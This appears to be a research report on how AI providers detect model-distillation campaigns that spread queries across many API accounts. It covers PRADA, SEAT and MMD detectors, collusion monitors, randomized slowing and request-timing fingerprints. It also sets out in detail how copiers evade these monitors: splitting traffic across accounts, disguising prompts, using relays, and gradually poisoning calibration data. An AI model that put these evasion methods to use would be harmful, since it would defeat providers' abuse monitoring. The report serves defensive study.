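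The three signs probably aren't independent. A legitimate company that pays for many accounts with one card is also likely to run the same software on all of them at the same times. If half of the legitimate accounts with shared cards also show the other two signs, those signs can at most double the ratio of 30, and the chance is then about 0.6%. A provider that multiplied the three ratios without checking would be badly overconfident, and would probably suspend some of its largest customers.

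### Replies and doubts about the evidence

Nearly all the public evidence about these campaigns comes from companies that compete with the ones they accuse. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its February attributions, citing IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that saw the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's public plans. These are the right kinds of evidence, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying records.

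OpenAI gave less support for its accusation. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it couldn't tell whether all the activity was related. Johnson pointed out that the post offers no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September, after American security agencies issued a joint warning about distillation. It said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and described distillation as a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic also considers distillation legitimate in general. The disagreement is about whether particular companies used false identities and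 stolen credentials to distil models without permission, which a general defence of the technique doesn't settle.

The accusers have political interests as well as commercial ones. Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation and tighter export controls, according to 新智元. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mocked the two companies for complaining about data theft. The allegations could still be true, but the accusers' interests are a reason to want independent evidence.

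According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, which is consistent with Anthropic's account. Accounts from two companies with separate records are stronger evidence than an account from one, though both companies have similar reasons to complain.

The per-account averages depend on whether the provider grouped the right accounts together, not on whether it named the right company, though grouping accounts is also a matter of judgement. If 1,000 of the 4,000 users in OpenAI's case had been unrelated people who sent one matching prompt each, the other 3,000 would have averaged 2.5 prompts a day instead of 2, still far too few to trigger a per-account limit.

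## Comparing what is asked instead of counting queries

A copier and a busy customer can send the same number of queries, in which case any limit on volume flags both or neither. Suppose two accounts each send 3,000 queries in a week, as many as Khilar used to improve a small model's school mathematics. One belongs to a shop whose support assistant answers questions about deliveries, and the other to someone working through a list of maths problems to train a model on the answers.

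Reading the queries one at a time doesn't help much either, because students also ask about maths. But a copier's queries change the mix of subjects. If 5% of a service's ordinary queries are about maths, a batch of 1,500 will contain about 75 of them, give or take eight by chance. If a copier who asks only about maths sends a tenth of the batch, the number rises to about 218. A provider doesn't know in advance which subject a copier will choose, so it needs a test that detects a change anywhere in the mix.

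### PRADA and SEAT

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early detector of this kind, designed to protect image classifiers. Previous researchers had measured how much of the range of possible inputs a client's queries covered, and raised an alarm when coverage passed a fixed level. Juuti and colleagues objected that a legitimate client might also explore widely, and instead looked at how each client's queries related to one another.

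Most copying attacks studied in the PRADA paper started with a few real images, altered them by a chosen amount, submitted the altered versions and repeated the process. PRADA measures the distance from each new image to the nearest earlier one that the model put in the same class. For an ordinary client, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker's distances bunch around a few values, because the attacker controls the size of the alterations.

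PRADA waits until it has about 100 distances from a client, discards the outliers and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how closely numbers follow a bell curve:

$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar d$ is the average distance, and the constants $a_i$ come from the spacing expected in a sample from a bell curve. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve well, and PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold.

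On a model that recognised handwritten digits, PRADA caught two of the attacks within 130 queries, soon after they switched from real images to altered ones, and raised no false alarms. It did worse on a model that recognised traffic signs, where it missed one attack completely at the threshold that avoided all false alarms. With a stricter threshold, it caught that attack after 440 queries, but raised many false alarms when the researchers simulated a self-driving car sending 30 pictures of the same sign as it approached. PRADA flagged these legitimate queries because the distances between them didn't follow a bell curve.

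An attacker could restore the bell curve by adding useless queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one. Counting queries could then detect an attack that PRADA missed, since the attacker's account would send many more of them.

PRADA's more serious weakness is that it examines each client separately. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could avoid detection by splitting the queries among enough clients. In the relay that Anthropic reported in 2026, accounts averaged about 56 requests each over ten days, so PRADA's test wouldn't have started on an average account.

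SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) also examines one account at a time. It uses an encoder, a model that converts each query into a list of numbers, to find accounts with many pairs of similar queries. Liu, Guo and Dong report in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) that SEAT originally flagged fewer than 0.05% of legitimate accounts on image data, and that attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

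Neither method transferred to text. When Liu, Guo and Dong applied the original procedures to written queries, PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of legitimate users, while SEAT flagged 15.0% and 14.3%. Both likelihood ratios are about 1, so a flag gave almost no evidence that a user was an attacker. One likely reason is that people copying language models can use ordinary sentences and questions instead of altering earlier queries step by step. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) had already listed both methods as unable to handle attackers who query a model with existing natural data.

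### Comparing a window of traffic with past traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong dropped the assumption that an attack comes from a single account. Their detector compares a window of 1,500 queries with past legitimate traffic. The queries can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

The first step is to convert every query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Queries with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The detector then measures the similarity of two embeddings $x$ and $y$ with a function called a kernel:

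$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The kernel is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. A common choice of $\sigma$ is the median distance between pairs of examples, which *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) calls the median heuristic. Liu, Guo and Dong averaged four kernels with bandwidths from half to four times that median, so that the result would depend less on any one bandwidth.

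The detector uses these similarities to calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, between the two sets of queries. For $m$ reference embeddings $r_i$ and $n$ incoming embeddings $w_j$, the estimate of its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(r_i,r_j)}{m(m-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(w_i,w_j)}{n(n-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(r_i,w_j)}{mn}$$

The first term is the average similarity between two reference queries, and the second is the average similarity between two incoming queries. Both leave out comparisons of a query with itself, which would always give 1. The third term subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference query and an incoming one.

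If the reference and incoming sets come from the same mix of queries, all three average similarities are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is instead 0.30 among reference queries, 0.50 among incoming queries and 0.25 between the two sets, the result is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. Here the incoming queries resemble one another more than they resemble past traffic, as they would if someone were working through a narrow subject.

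The detector compares each incoming window with 20 random batches of past legitimate queries and averages the scores. To set the threshold, Liu, Guo and Dong compared 1,000 pairs of legitimate batches and took the 95th percentile of the scores. They needed no examples of attacks, which is useful because a provider can't know how the next attacker will choose queries.

The measured false-positive rate was 0.3%, lower than the 5% one might expect from this threshold. This is mostly because the threshold allows for the random variation in a single comparison, while an average of 20 comparisons varies less. With only one reference batch, the false-positive rate was 5.3%.

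### Detection at different attack shares

Liu, Guo and Dong tested fourteen combinations of attack queries and normal queries, each with three random seeds. They compared MMD with six other methods, which they adapted to use the same embeddings, windows and legitimate calibration data. The table includes three of the six. Mahalanobis distance measures how far each query is from the centre of past legitimate traffic, allowing for how widely that traffic varies.

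| Method | Legitimate windows flagged | Attackers send 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

PRADA did better here than with its original procedure, partly because the adapted version raised an alarm when its score was unusually high or low. It still missed more than a fifth of windows that contained only attack queries. In one combination, it flagged 36% of windows that were half attack queries and none that were entirely attack queries, so its score did not reliably track the attack.

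Mahalanobis distance caught more attacks than MMD at a 5% share, but it also raised far more false alarms. A service with a million queries a day would fill about 667 windows. If all the queries were legitimate, MMD would flag about two windows a day and Mahalanobis distance about 95. At a 5% share, the likelihood ratio is roughly 200 for MMD and 5 for Mahalanobis distance. The figure of 200 is imprecise because it is based on about six false alarms in 2,100 windows, some of which came from the same data.

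Detection rates also varied widely between attacks. In eight of the combinations, the attacker used either random words or real sentences from Wikipedia. At a 5% share, MMD caught an average of 82.5% of the windows with random words, but 18.0% of those with real sentences. It caught 4% when the real sentences were mixed with questions from two reading-comprehension datasets. A copier who wants useful answers from a modern chatbot will send sensible prompts, so the 59.0% average may overstate how often MMD would catch one.

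### Why small shares are hard to detect

The mathematics of MMD explains why detection falls so quickly as the attack gets smaller. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) gives an equivalent definition, in which squared MMD is the squared distance between the averages of the two groups after the kernel has mapped them into another space. If attackers send a share $\rho$ of the queries in a window, they move its average only a fraction $\rho$ of the way from legitimate traffic to pure attack traffic. Squaring the distance gives

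$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{window},\text{legitimate})=\rho^2 D$$

where $D$ is the squared MMD between pure attack traffic and legitimate traffic. At a 10% share, only 1% of the signal remains. At 5%, only a quarter of 1% remains.

A larger window helps because doubling the number of queries roughly halves the random differences between two legitimate batches. Halving the attackers' share cuts the signal to a quarter, so the provider needs a window about four times as large. In tests on five of the combinations, MMD caught 74.4% of attacks at a 5% share with 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% with 100 queries. At a 10% share, the rates were 93.6% and 4.8%.

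When attack queries made up at least a quarter of the traffic, 100 queries were enough to catch nearly every attack. A window that short should therefore work against a copier who uses an account only for copying. At the 480 exchanges a day calculated above for Alibaba's alleged campaign, an account would fill a 100-query window in five hours and a 1,500-query window in about three days. A copier who needs only 3,000 answers would already have half of them by the end of the longer window.

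Windows that combine the whole service's traffic dilute the copier's queries. On a service that handled 500 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's alleged 1.7 million would be 0.34% of the traffic, far below the smallest share in these tests. The provider would have to divide the traffic into smaller groups and hope that one contained a high concentration of the copier's accounts.

Flagging a window also doesn't show which queries or accounts are responsible. *RAPID* (2026), a study of defences for image generators, describes a detector in Claude Fable 5 that identifies individual requests related to distillation and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. To do that with only a flagged window, a provider would also have to downgrade every legitimate customer in it.

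### Adaptive attackers and contaminated reference data

Liu, Guo and Dong also tested attackers who chose their queries to look more like legitimate traffic. The attackers were copying a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. At a 5% share, one version of this strategy reduced detection from 84% to 70%, and the other reduced it to 78%. At 10% and above, MMD still detected every attack.

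The copies' accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%. Guessing would be right about half the time on this task, so the copies lost roughly a third of their advantage over guessing, a large loss for a modest reduction in detection. But the experiment covered only one simple task, and Liu, Guo and Dong note that an attacker could put more effort into imitating ordinary users.

Contaminated reference data hurt the detector's performance much more. The detector treats past traffic as legitimate, but a provider may have collected that traffic during an undiscovered campaign. The table gives the share of windows that MMD flagged when some of the reference data came from attackers.

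| Attack queries in reference data | Legitimate windows | 5% attack windows | 10% attack windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

These numbers follow from the same formula. If attackers contributed a share $c$ of the reference data, the signal becomes $(\rho-c)^2D$, which grows with the difference between the two shares, whichever is larger. With 5% contamination, a window with 5% attack queries looks normal, and a legitimate window is as far from the reference as a 5% attack would be from clean data. MMD accordingly flagged 62.7% of legitimate windows, close to the 59.7% of 5% attacks that it caught with clean reference data.

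Heavy contamination might be noticeable because the provider would suddenly get many more alarms. Contamination of 1% is harder to spot because it left the false-positive rate unchanged, even though it cut detection of 5% attacks almost in half. Liu, Guo and Dong recommend keeping a trusted set of older queries and controlling what enters the reference data.

### What the test datasets leave out

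Only one of the fourteen combinations used real chatbot queries as its normal traffic, and those were all about medicine. The others used standard research datasets such as film reviews, news articles and reading-comprehension questions. Real API traffic mixes many tasks and languages and includes long conversations and agents' tool calls, none of which the study tested.

The legitimate windows were also random samples from the same dataset as the reference queries. Real queries arrive in bursts. For example, thousands of students may ask about the same maths topic the night before an exam, which would change the mix of queries just as a copier would. When Khilar ran the MMD test on real weekly chat logs with a target of 1% false alarms, the actual rate was 11.6%, and the test caught 60% of campaigns that used a maths dataset.

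A company that uses a general-purpose model only to sort film reviews will send queries very unlike the service's overall traffic. If the detector monitored that company individually, it would probably flag nearly every window, for the same reason that it caught nearly every window of pure attack traffic. The 0.3% false-positive rate doesn't include customers like this, because the normal users in the study matched the reference data by design.

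A provider could instead compare each customer's queries with that customer's own past queries. The film-review company would then look normal, but so would a copier who had been asking the same kinds of questions since opening the account. New accounts, including those a campaign opens to replace banned ones, would have no history to compare.

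## One campaign spread over many accounts

A campaign that splits its queries among enough accounts leaves each one with a short, unremarkable history. If someone copying a model divides 3,000 maths questions among 50 accounts over two weeks, each account sends about four a day, too few for any practical volume limit to flag. In 2023, Yao and colleagues knew of no countermeasure against extraction by several clients working together.

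Providers usually try to link such accounts through payment details, network addresses and other metadata. Khilar's October 2026 study examines the case where this has failed and the provider has only the queries. A second study, from November, adds the times when requests arrive and finish.

### A test on real chat logs

Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised internet address as an account. Khilar designed the monitor using about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The later weeks give the fairer result because a design usually looks better on the weeks it was tuned on than on new ones.

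The campaigns were simulated. In each, 50 colluding accounts replaced ordinary ones and together sent about 1,640 queries a week. That is about 33 per account, roughly what a typical ordinary account sent, so a volume threshold low enough to flag the colluders would also have flagged about half of the ordinary accounts. The target was to raise an alarm in at most 1% of weeks without a campaign. In the final test, an alarm counted as a detection only if the same week's traffic without the campaign did not raise one.

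### Why ordinary users set the limit

Ordinary users often ask similar things at the same time, as students do before an exam, and a company's software may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. Khilar calls this benign coordination. A monitor that searches for the most coordinated group of accounts will therefore find one every week, even when there is no campaign.

The provider therefore has to set the threshold according to the most distinctive group of ordinary users. If $M$ is that group's score in a week without a campaign, the threshold $B_\alpha$ for a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ satisfies

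$$P(M>B_\alpha)=\alpha$$

and a campaign is visible only if its own score is higher than $B_\alpha$. In one population of 250 accounts, the group that the monitor picked out had a median score of 1.27 when there was no campaign, but 1% of the scores were above 3.28. A campaign scoring 3 would stand out far more than the groups the provider usually sees and would still escape.

A better score can't solve this problem if some ordinary groups behave exactly as the campaign does. Suppose such a group appears in 5% of weeks. A monitor that always caught the campaign would also raise an alarm in each of those weeks, so its false-alarm rate would be at least 5%. To keep that rate at 1%, it can flag at most one in five of these groups, and so at most 20% of campaigns. In general, if a matching group appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks and the false-alarm rate is limited to $\alpha$, the detection rate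 can't exceed $\alpha/\pi$.

In a simulation with 100 accounts querying an image classifier, one set of detectors went from catching every campaign to catching none when a single tight cluster of ordinary accounts was added.

### How the monitor finds accounts that move together

The monitor converts every query into an embedding, then summarises each account's queries as a fingerprint, a list of numbers that records which topics the account repeatedly asks about. It compares the fingerprint with the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic so that popular topics don't count as unusual. The remainder is the account's deviation, $y_a$. Two accounts working through the same maths dataset will deviate in similar directions.

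After removing any change common to all accounts that week, the monitor compares the directions of each pair of deviations:

$$r_{ab}=\frac{y_a\cdot y_b}{\lVert y_a\rVert\,\lVert y_b\rVert}$$

This value is 1 when the two accounts deviate in the same direction, 0 when their deviations are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Dividing by the lengths of the deviations prevents an account with one strong interest, such as a student who asks only about chemistry, from dominating the comparison.

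The denominator also makes the monitor harder to evade by adding ordinary queries. Suppose two colluding accounts deviate by (6, 1) and (6, −1) on two topics. The product in the numerator is 35 and $r_{ab}$ is 0.95. If half of each account's queries were ordinary, the deviations would shrink to about (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5). The product would fall to 8.75, but $r_{ab}$ would still be 0.95. An earlier version of the monitor used only the product and missed most campaigns of this kind. Real accounts also vary at random, and that variation doesn't shrink with the deviation, so ordinary queries still make a campaign somewhat harder to detect.

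The next step is to find the strongest pattern in the table of all pairs. In mathematical terms this is the table's leading eigenvector, which gives every account a weight according to how closely it follows the pattern. The smallest set of accounts that carries half of the total weight becomes the suspect group. Its score is

$$T=\ln S_{\text{broad}}-\ln S_{\text{fine}}$$

where $S_{\text{broad}}$ measures how strongly the group's queries concentrate on a subject and $S_{\text{fine}}$ how strongly they cluster as near-duplicates, each relative to unrelated queries. If the values are 20 and 2, the score is ln 10, or 2.3. If near-duplicates raise the second value to 10, the score falls to 0.7. Changes in the week's overall traffic affect both values and largely cancel out.

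Finally, the monitor compares this score with the scores from whole past weeks. Khilar found that thresholds fixed on early weeks raised alarms in 12% of later weeks without a campaign, instead of the intended 1%. Shuffling accounts or queries to build artificial "normal" weeks doesn't work either, because it removes the coordination between ordinary users that the threshold has to allow for.

The same table of pairs also measures benign coordination. The strongest pattern among ordinary accounts was 1.14 times as strong as in shuffled traffic during the weeks used for design, and 2.22 times as strong during the 17 later weeks. The service and the method were the same in both periods, so a provider can't measure benign coordination once and assume it won't change.

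### Results on the 17 unseen weeks

The table shows the share of weeks in which four versions of the monitor detected each kind of traffic. The first two columns compare the earlier version, which lets large deviations dominate, with the version that uses only direction. The third version uses direction but scores up to 20 groups a week, and the fourth counts the queries on each topic and compares the counts with those from recent weeks.

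| Traffic | Size and direction | Direction only | Direction, many groups | Queries per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Maths dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% | 61% |
| Half maths dataset, half ordinary queries | 0% | 57% | 0% | 37% |
| Random real queries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Maths benchmark run from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% | 46% |
| Maths benchmark run from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% | 46% |

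Khilar repeated the test with a different embedding model and again with larger weekly populations. In all three set-ups, the versions that compared accounts caught the maths dataset in 86% to 100% of weeks. The direction-only version caught the half-ordinary campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the set-up and the random draw. Monitors that examined accounts one at a time had caught at most 1% of the campaigns in the design weeks.

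Counting queries per topic did fairly well for such a simple rule, but its false-alarm rate rose to 6.2% with the other embedding model and 11.3% in the larger populations. The count also doesn't take into account who sent the queries, so an alarm doesn't identify the accounts involved. At a 1% false-alarm rate in the design weeks, the maximum mean discrepancy test from Liu, Guo and Dong caught 58% of maths campaigns, while the size-and-direction version caught 80%.

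The good results depend on the campaign having a narrow subject. In the design weeks, the size-and-direction version caught 62% of campaigns that used a programming dataset, but only 1% of those that used a broad collection of instructions.

An alarm also flags only part of a campaign. When the size-and-direction version raised an alarm in the design weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign, or about 6 to 16 of its 50 accounts. The flagged accounts give a human reviewer a good place to start, but banning them would leave most of the campaign running.

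The false-alarm rates are less certain than the number of samples suggests, because accounts in the same week share the same deadlines and news. The direction-only version raised no false alarms in 960 samples of accounts from 24 design weeks. If the samples were independent, the true rate would almost certainly be below 0.3%. But with only 24 independent weeks, a true rate of about 12% ($1-0.05^{1/24}$) would still produce no false alarms 5% of the time.

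### Benchmark runs look like distillation

The last two rows of the table come from groups of accounts working through GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, as a company might do to evaluate a model. The benchmark run triggered the direction-only version every week when it was spread over ten accounts, as distillation did, and about a third as often when it was spread over three. The other two versions that compared accounts flagged both the ten-account and three-account runs about as often as they flagged distillation.

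The monitor detects groups of accounts concentrating on a topic that is rare in ordinary traffic. It can't determine whether a group wants to train a model, test one or finish a problem sheet. Khilar had expected it to detect generated datasets because they contain few near-duplicates, but the experiments didn't support this. Sending four rephrased versions of each problem reduced detection only from 88% to 80%, and the monitor detected questions written by people more often than generated ones.

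### Small campaigns in large populations

The colluders made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in these tests. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, the same 50 colluders would make up 0.05%. Khilar built larger populations by combining accounts from different weeks and tested the size-and-direction version on them.

| Accounts | Colluders' share | Campaigns the monitor caught | Campaigns whose true members scored above the threshold |
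|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

These results are optimistic because the thresholds came from the test data, which a provider couldn't have in advance. Even so, the last column shows that the campaign remained distinctive enough at every size. The monitor failed because it picked the wrong accounts. A larger population has more coordinated groups of ordinary users, and one of them usually produced a stronger pattern than the campaign did.

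Scoring many groups recovered 93% to 100% of the unmixed campaigns, again with thresholds taken from the test data. With thresholds a provider could set beforehand, the method's false-alarm rate was at least 5%. No version combined a low false-alarm rate with useful detection when colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or fewer. In the earlier example of 3,500 campaign accounts on a service with a million, colluders make up about 0.35% of accounts.

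Dividing the population into smaller groups helps detection only if the colluders stay together. When each group contained one colluder, every detector failed in all 352 tests. A single provider also may not see the whole campaign. Anthropic says proxy services spread their traffic across its API and other companies' cloud platforms.

Comparing queries seems to work far better for extending a list of suspect accounts than for starting one. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign by adding the accounts whose deviations most closely matched those of the known accounts. This test used populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, so it is a best case.

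### The square-root law

Even an ideal monitor would miss a small enough campaign. Suppose a share $p$ of ordinary queries concerns the subject a copier wants. Then $n$ ordinary queries will include about $pn$ on that subject, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, and a copier can hide a modest number of extra queries within this random variation.

If the copier raises the share from $p$ to $c$, each query provides on average about $(c-p)^2/2p(1-p)$ units of evidence, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A test with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ needs about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ units in total. Writing $m=n(c-p)$ for the number of extra useful queries, the copier stays below that total as long as

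$$\frac{m^2}{2p(1-p)n}\leq\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\quad\text{or}\quad m\leq\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

In the WildChat data, 1.48% of queries were about suitable maths. A campaign sending 1,640 queries a week sends 19,680 in twelve weeks, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% the limit is

$$m=\sqrt{2\times0.0148\times0.9852\times19{,}680\times\ln 100}\approx 51$$

The same number of ordinary queries would include about 291 on maths anyway. The copier could therefore send about 342 useful queries in twelve weeks, or roughly seven from each of the 50 accounts, compared with the 3,000 needed in the earlier example. Sending four times as many queries would only double the number of maths queries the copier could send beyond the ordinary number, to about 103, and would halve their share of the traffic.

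This limit applies to a monitor that knows which accounts to watch, and detection is much harder without that knowledge. One simulated campaign went almost entirely undetected even though about half of its 1,640 weekly queries were on maths. By the same theory, an ideal monitor that knew the campaign's 50 accounts would need only three or four of their queries to detect it.

The theory also treats ordinary queries as independent draws from the overall mix. But a real maths student may ask about little else, and would look as suspicious as a colluder. Khilar therefore worked out a second limit based on the number of accounts asking mostly about maths. About 0.25% of ordinary accounts did so in a given week, which would be 250 on a service with 100,000 accounts. Over twelve weeks, an attacker could add only about 14 more before an ideal monitor noticed the increase.

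### The price of hiding

A campaign that escapes detection may still be of little use to the copier. To measure this, Khilar trained a small student model, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected. The student initially solved 3.5% of the GSM8K problems. The table gives its improvement after 3,000 queries and the direction-only version's weekly detection rate.

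| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Share of the dataset campaign's gain | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths dataset | 10.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Half maths dataset, half ordinary queries | 7.6 | 73% | 50–57% |
| Real users' queries, with more maths than usual | 2.2 | 21% | At most 4% |
| Maths problems reworded to resemble users' queries | 4.4 | 42% | About 0% |

The campaigns that escaped every detector kept at most 42% of the gain. Ordinary queries taught the student nothing about maths, so when they made up half of a campaign, the student learned about as much as it would have from a campaign half the size without them. The campaigns that looked most like ordinary traffic ran out of prompts, because few were both useful and hard to tell from real users' prompts. Only 7.9% of the reworded problems passed as a real user's.

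The 42% figure is tentative. It comes from one small student model, one benchmark and two training runs. A gain of 4.4 points means 18 more correct answers out of 400. A model with just 1.5 billion parameters did the rewording, and a stronger one might have produced a much larger number of convincing prompts.

When the student already had most of the skill, mixing in ordinary queries to hide the distillation also made no measurable difference to how much it learned. Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small model, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts and no more from 900, probably because it was mainly learning how to format its answers. Most developers accused of distillation already have capable models, so the results for a student that starts almost from scratch may overstate how much hiding would reduce their gains.

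A provider can also accumulate evidence over time. If each week of a campaign adds $D$ units of evidence on average, the best test takes about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ weeks to detect it, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that is about 2.3 weeks when $D$ is 2 and 23 weeks when $D$ is 0.2. Hiding therefore delays detection, and the delay may be long enough for a copier to finish.

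Waiting for the first weekly alarm is faster, but false alarms accumulate. At a false-alarm rate of 1.9% a week, the chance of at least one in 16 weeks is $1-0.981^{16}$, or about 26%. Khilar tried a stricter method that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. With the size-and-direction version, this method took about three weeks to catch even the undisguised maths campaign. Nobody has measured how long it would take with the direction-only version.

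### Poisoned calibration

All these thresholds depend on past traffic being mostly legitimate. When a campaign grew gradually during the eight weeks before the test, the detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for the direction-only version and from 89% to zero for the version that scored many groups. Khilar considered this the most serious threat to every detector in the study.

A longer history gives only limited protection against this problem. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the score that only 1% of past samples exceeded. With 1,000 past samples, the ten highest scores lie above it, so 11 contaminated samples with high scores are enough to raise the threshold to the campaign's own level. The maximum mean discrepancy test has a similar weakness, but in that test the contamination shifts the reference traffic.

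Khilar recommends keeping an old, fixed copy of the reference data alongside the current one and checking how the thresholds change. In the design weeks, a fixed reference raised detection of a gradual campaign from 12% to 44%. It also raised the false-alarm rate to 5.2%, because ordinary traffic had changed since the copy was made.

### Slowing accounts at random

A provider can run an experiment instead of relying on history. It slows down a suspect group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether a second group, chosen in advance, becomes busier in those weeks. An increase would suggest that somebody is moving work between the two groups.

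Twelve weekly coin tosses give $2^{12}$ possible schedules, or 4,094 after excluding the two that slow the group every week or never. The provider calculates the effect each schedule would have shown in the same traffic. If only 20 schedules would have shown an effect at least as large as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is 20/4,094, or about 0.5%. This holds however coordinated or changeable ordinary traffic is, because the provider made the coin tosses itself.

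In simulations, Khilar got one false result in 120 runs at the 1% level. When half of a campaign's accounts were in the slowed group, the test caught every campaign that quickly moved its work elsewhere, and campaigns that abandoned the work lost 40% of their output. But a legitimate team that shared a queue of tasks triggered the test in 82% to 98% of runs. Each detection would also have required slowing about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts. A copier could also finish within twelve weeks.

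### Why relays are the hardest case

The undetected campaigns in these tests ran short of useful prompts that looked natural. A relay doesn't have this problem because its customers supply such prompts. The relay that Anthropic reported also averaged only about six requests per account per day, so its volume per account doesn't expose it either.

If the requests on a relay's accounts follow exactly the same patterns as ordinary customers' requests, a monitor that reads only queries can't tell them apart. The same argument applies to a campaign that matches one ordinary group, except that the relay matches customers in general. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, however, and real ones may match less closely. An account that carries several strangers' conversations might jump between subjects in ways one person wouldn't, and a relay that forwards only its most valuable requests would have an unusual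 mix of requests.

### What request timing adds

In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) calls the part of a campaign's software that chooses which account sends each request the dispatcher. Khilar looks for traces of it in when each request arrives and when its answer finishes, both of which a provider can record. The method doesn't use the text of the queries, so it could work on relays and on campaigns with natural-looking prompts.

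Suppose that eight worker programs share 40 accounts, and that each sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends the next. At most eight accounts are ever busy at once. When one falls idle, another soon becomes busy, so the accounts seem to take turns. Independent customers don't do this. If $X_i$ is the number of requests in progress on account $i$ and $N$ is the total, the ratio

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)}{\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(X_i)}$$

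is about 1 for independent accounts. For workers that are each busy a share $p$ of the time and choose among $M$ accounts at random, it is

$$R=\frac{1-p}{1-p/M}$$

If workers are busy 80% of the time and there are 40 accounts, $R$ is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.20, so the total varies about a fifth as much as it would if the accounts were independent.

Timing worked best for extending a list of known accounts. Starting from 20% of a pool, Khilar ranked the other accounts by whether they were busy when the known ones were idle, started just after the known ones finished, or were busy at the same moments. For four kinds of pool, the ranking separated the remaining members from unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. The result held among 742 accounts in a live test, and also when simulated pools were added to three hours of records from Chutes, a public AI service, with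 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. For other kinds of pool in the live tests, the AUC was mostly between 0.64 and 0.90, and one kind was no better than chance.

A high AUC still leaves a base-rate problem. Suppose 32 members of a pool are still hidden among 3,000 other accounts, and the AUC is 0.95. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the members also flags 1% of the other accounts. That gives 16 correct flags and 30 false ones, which is good enough for choosing accounts to investigate but not for banning them.

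The method also depends on reliably identifying the first accounts, perhaps with a content classifier. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), one of these defences is a classifier with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of their first attack. Timing would be fast enough to find related accounts before such a ban.

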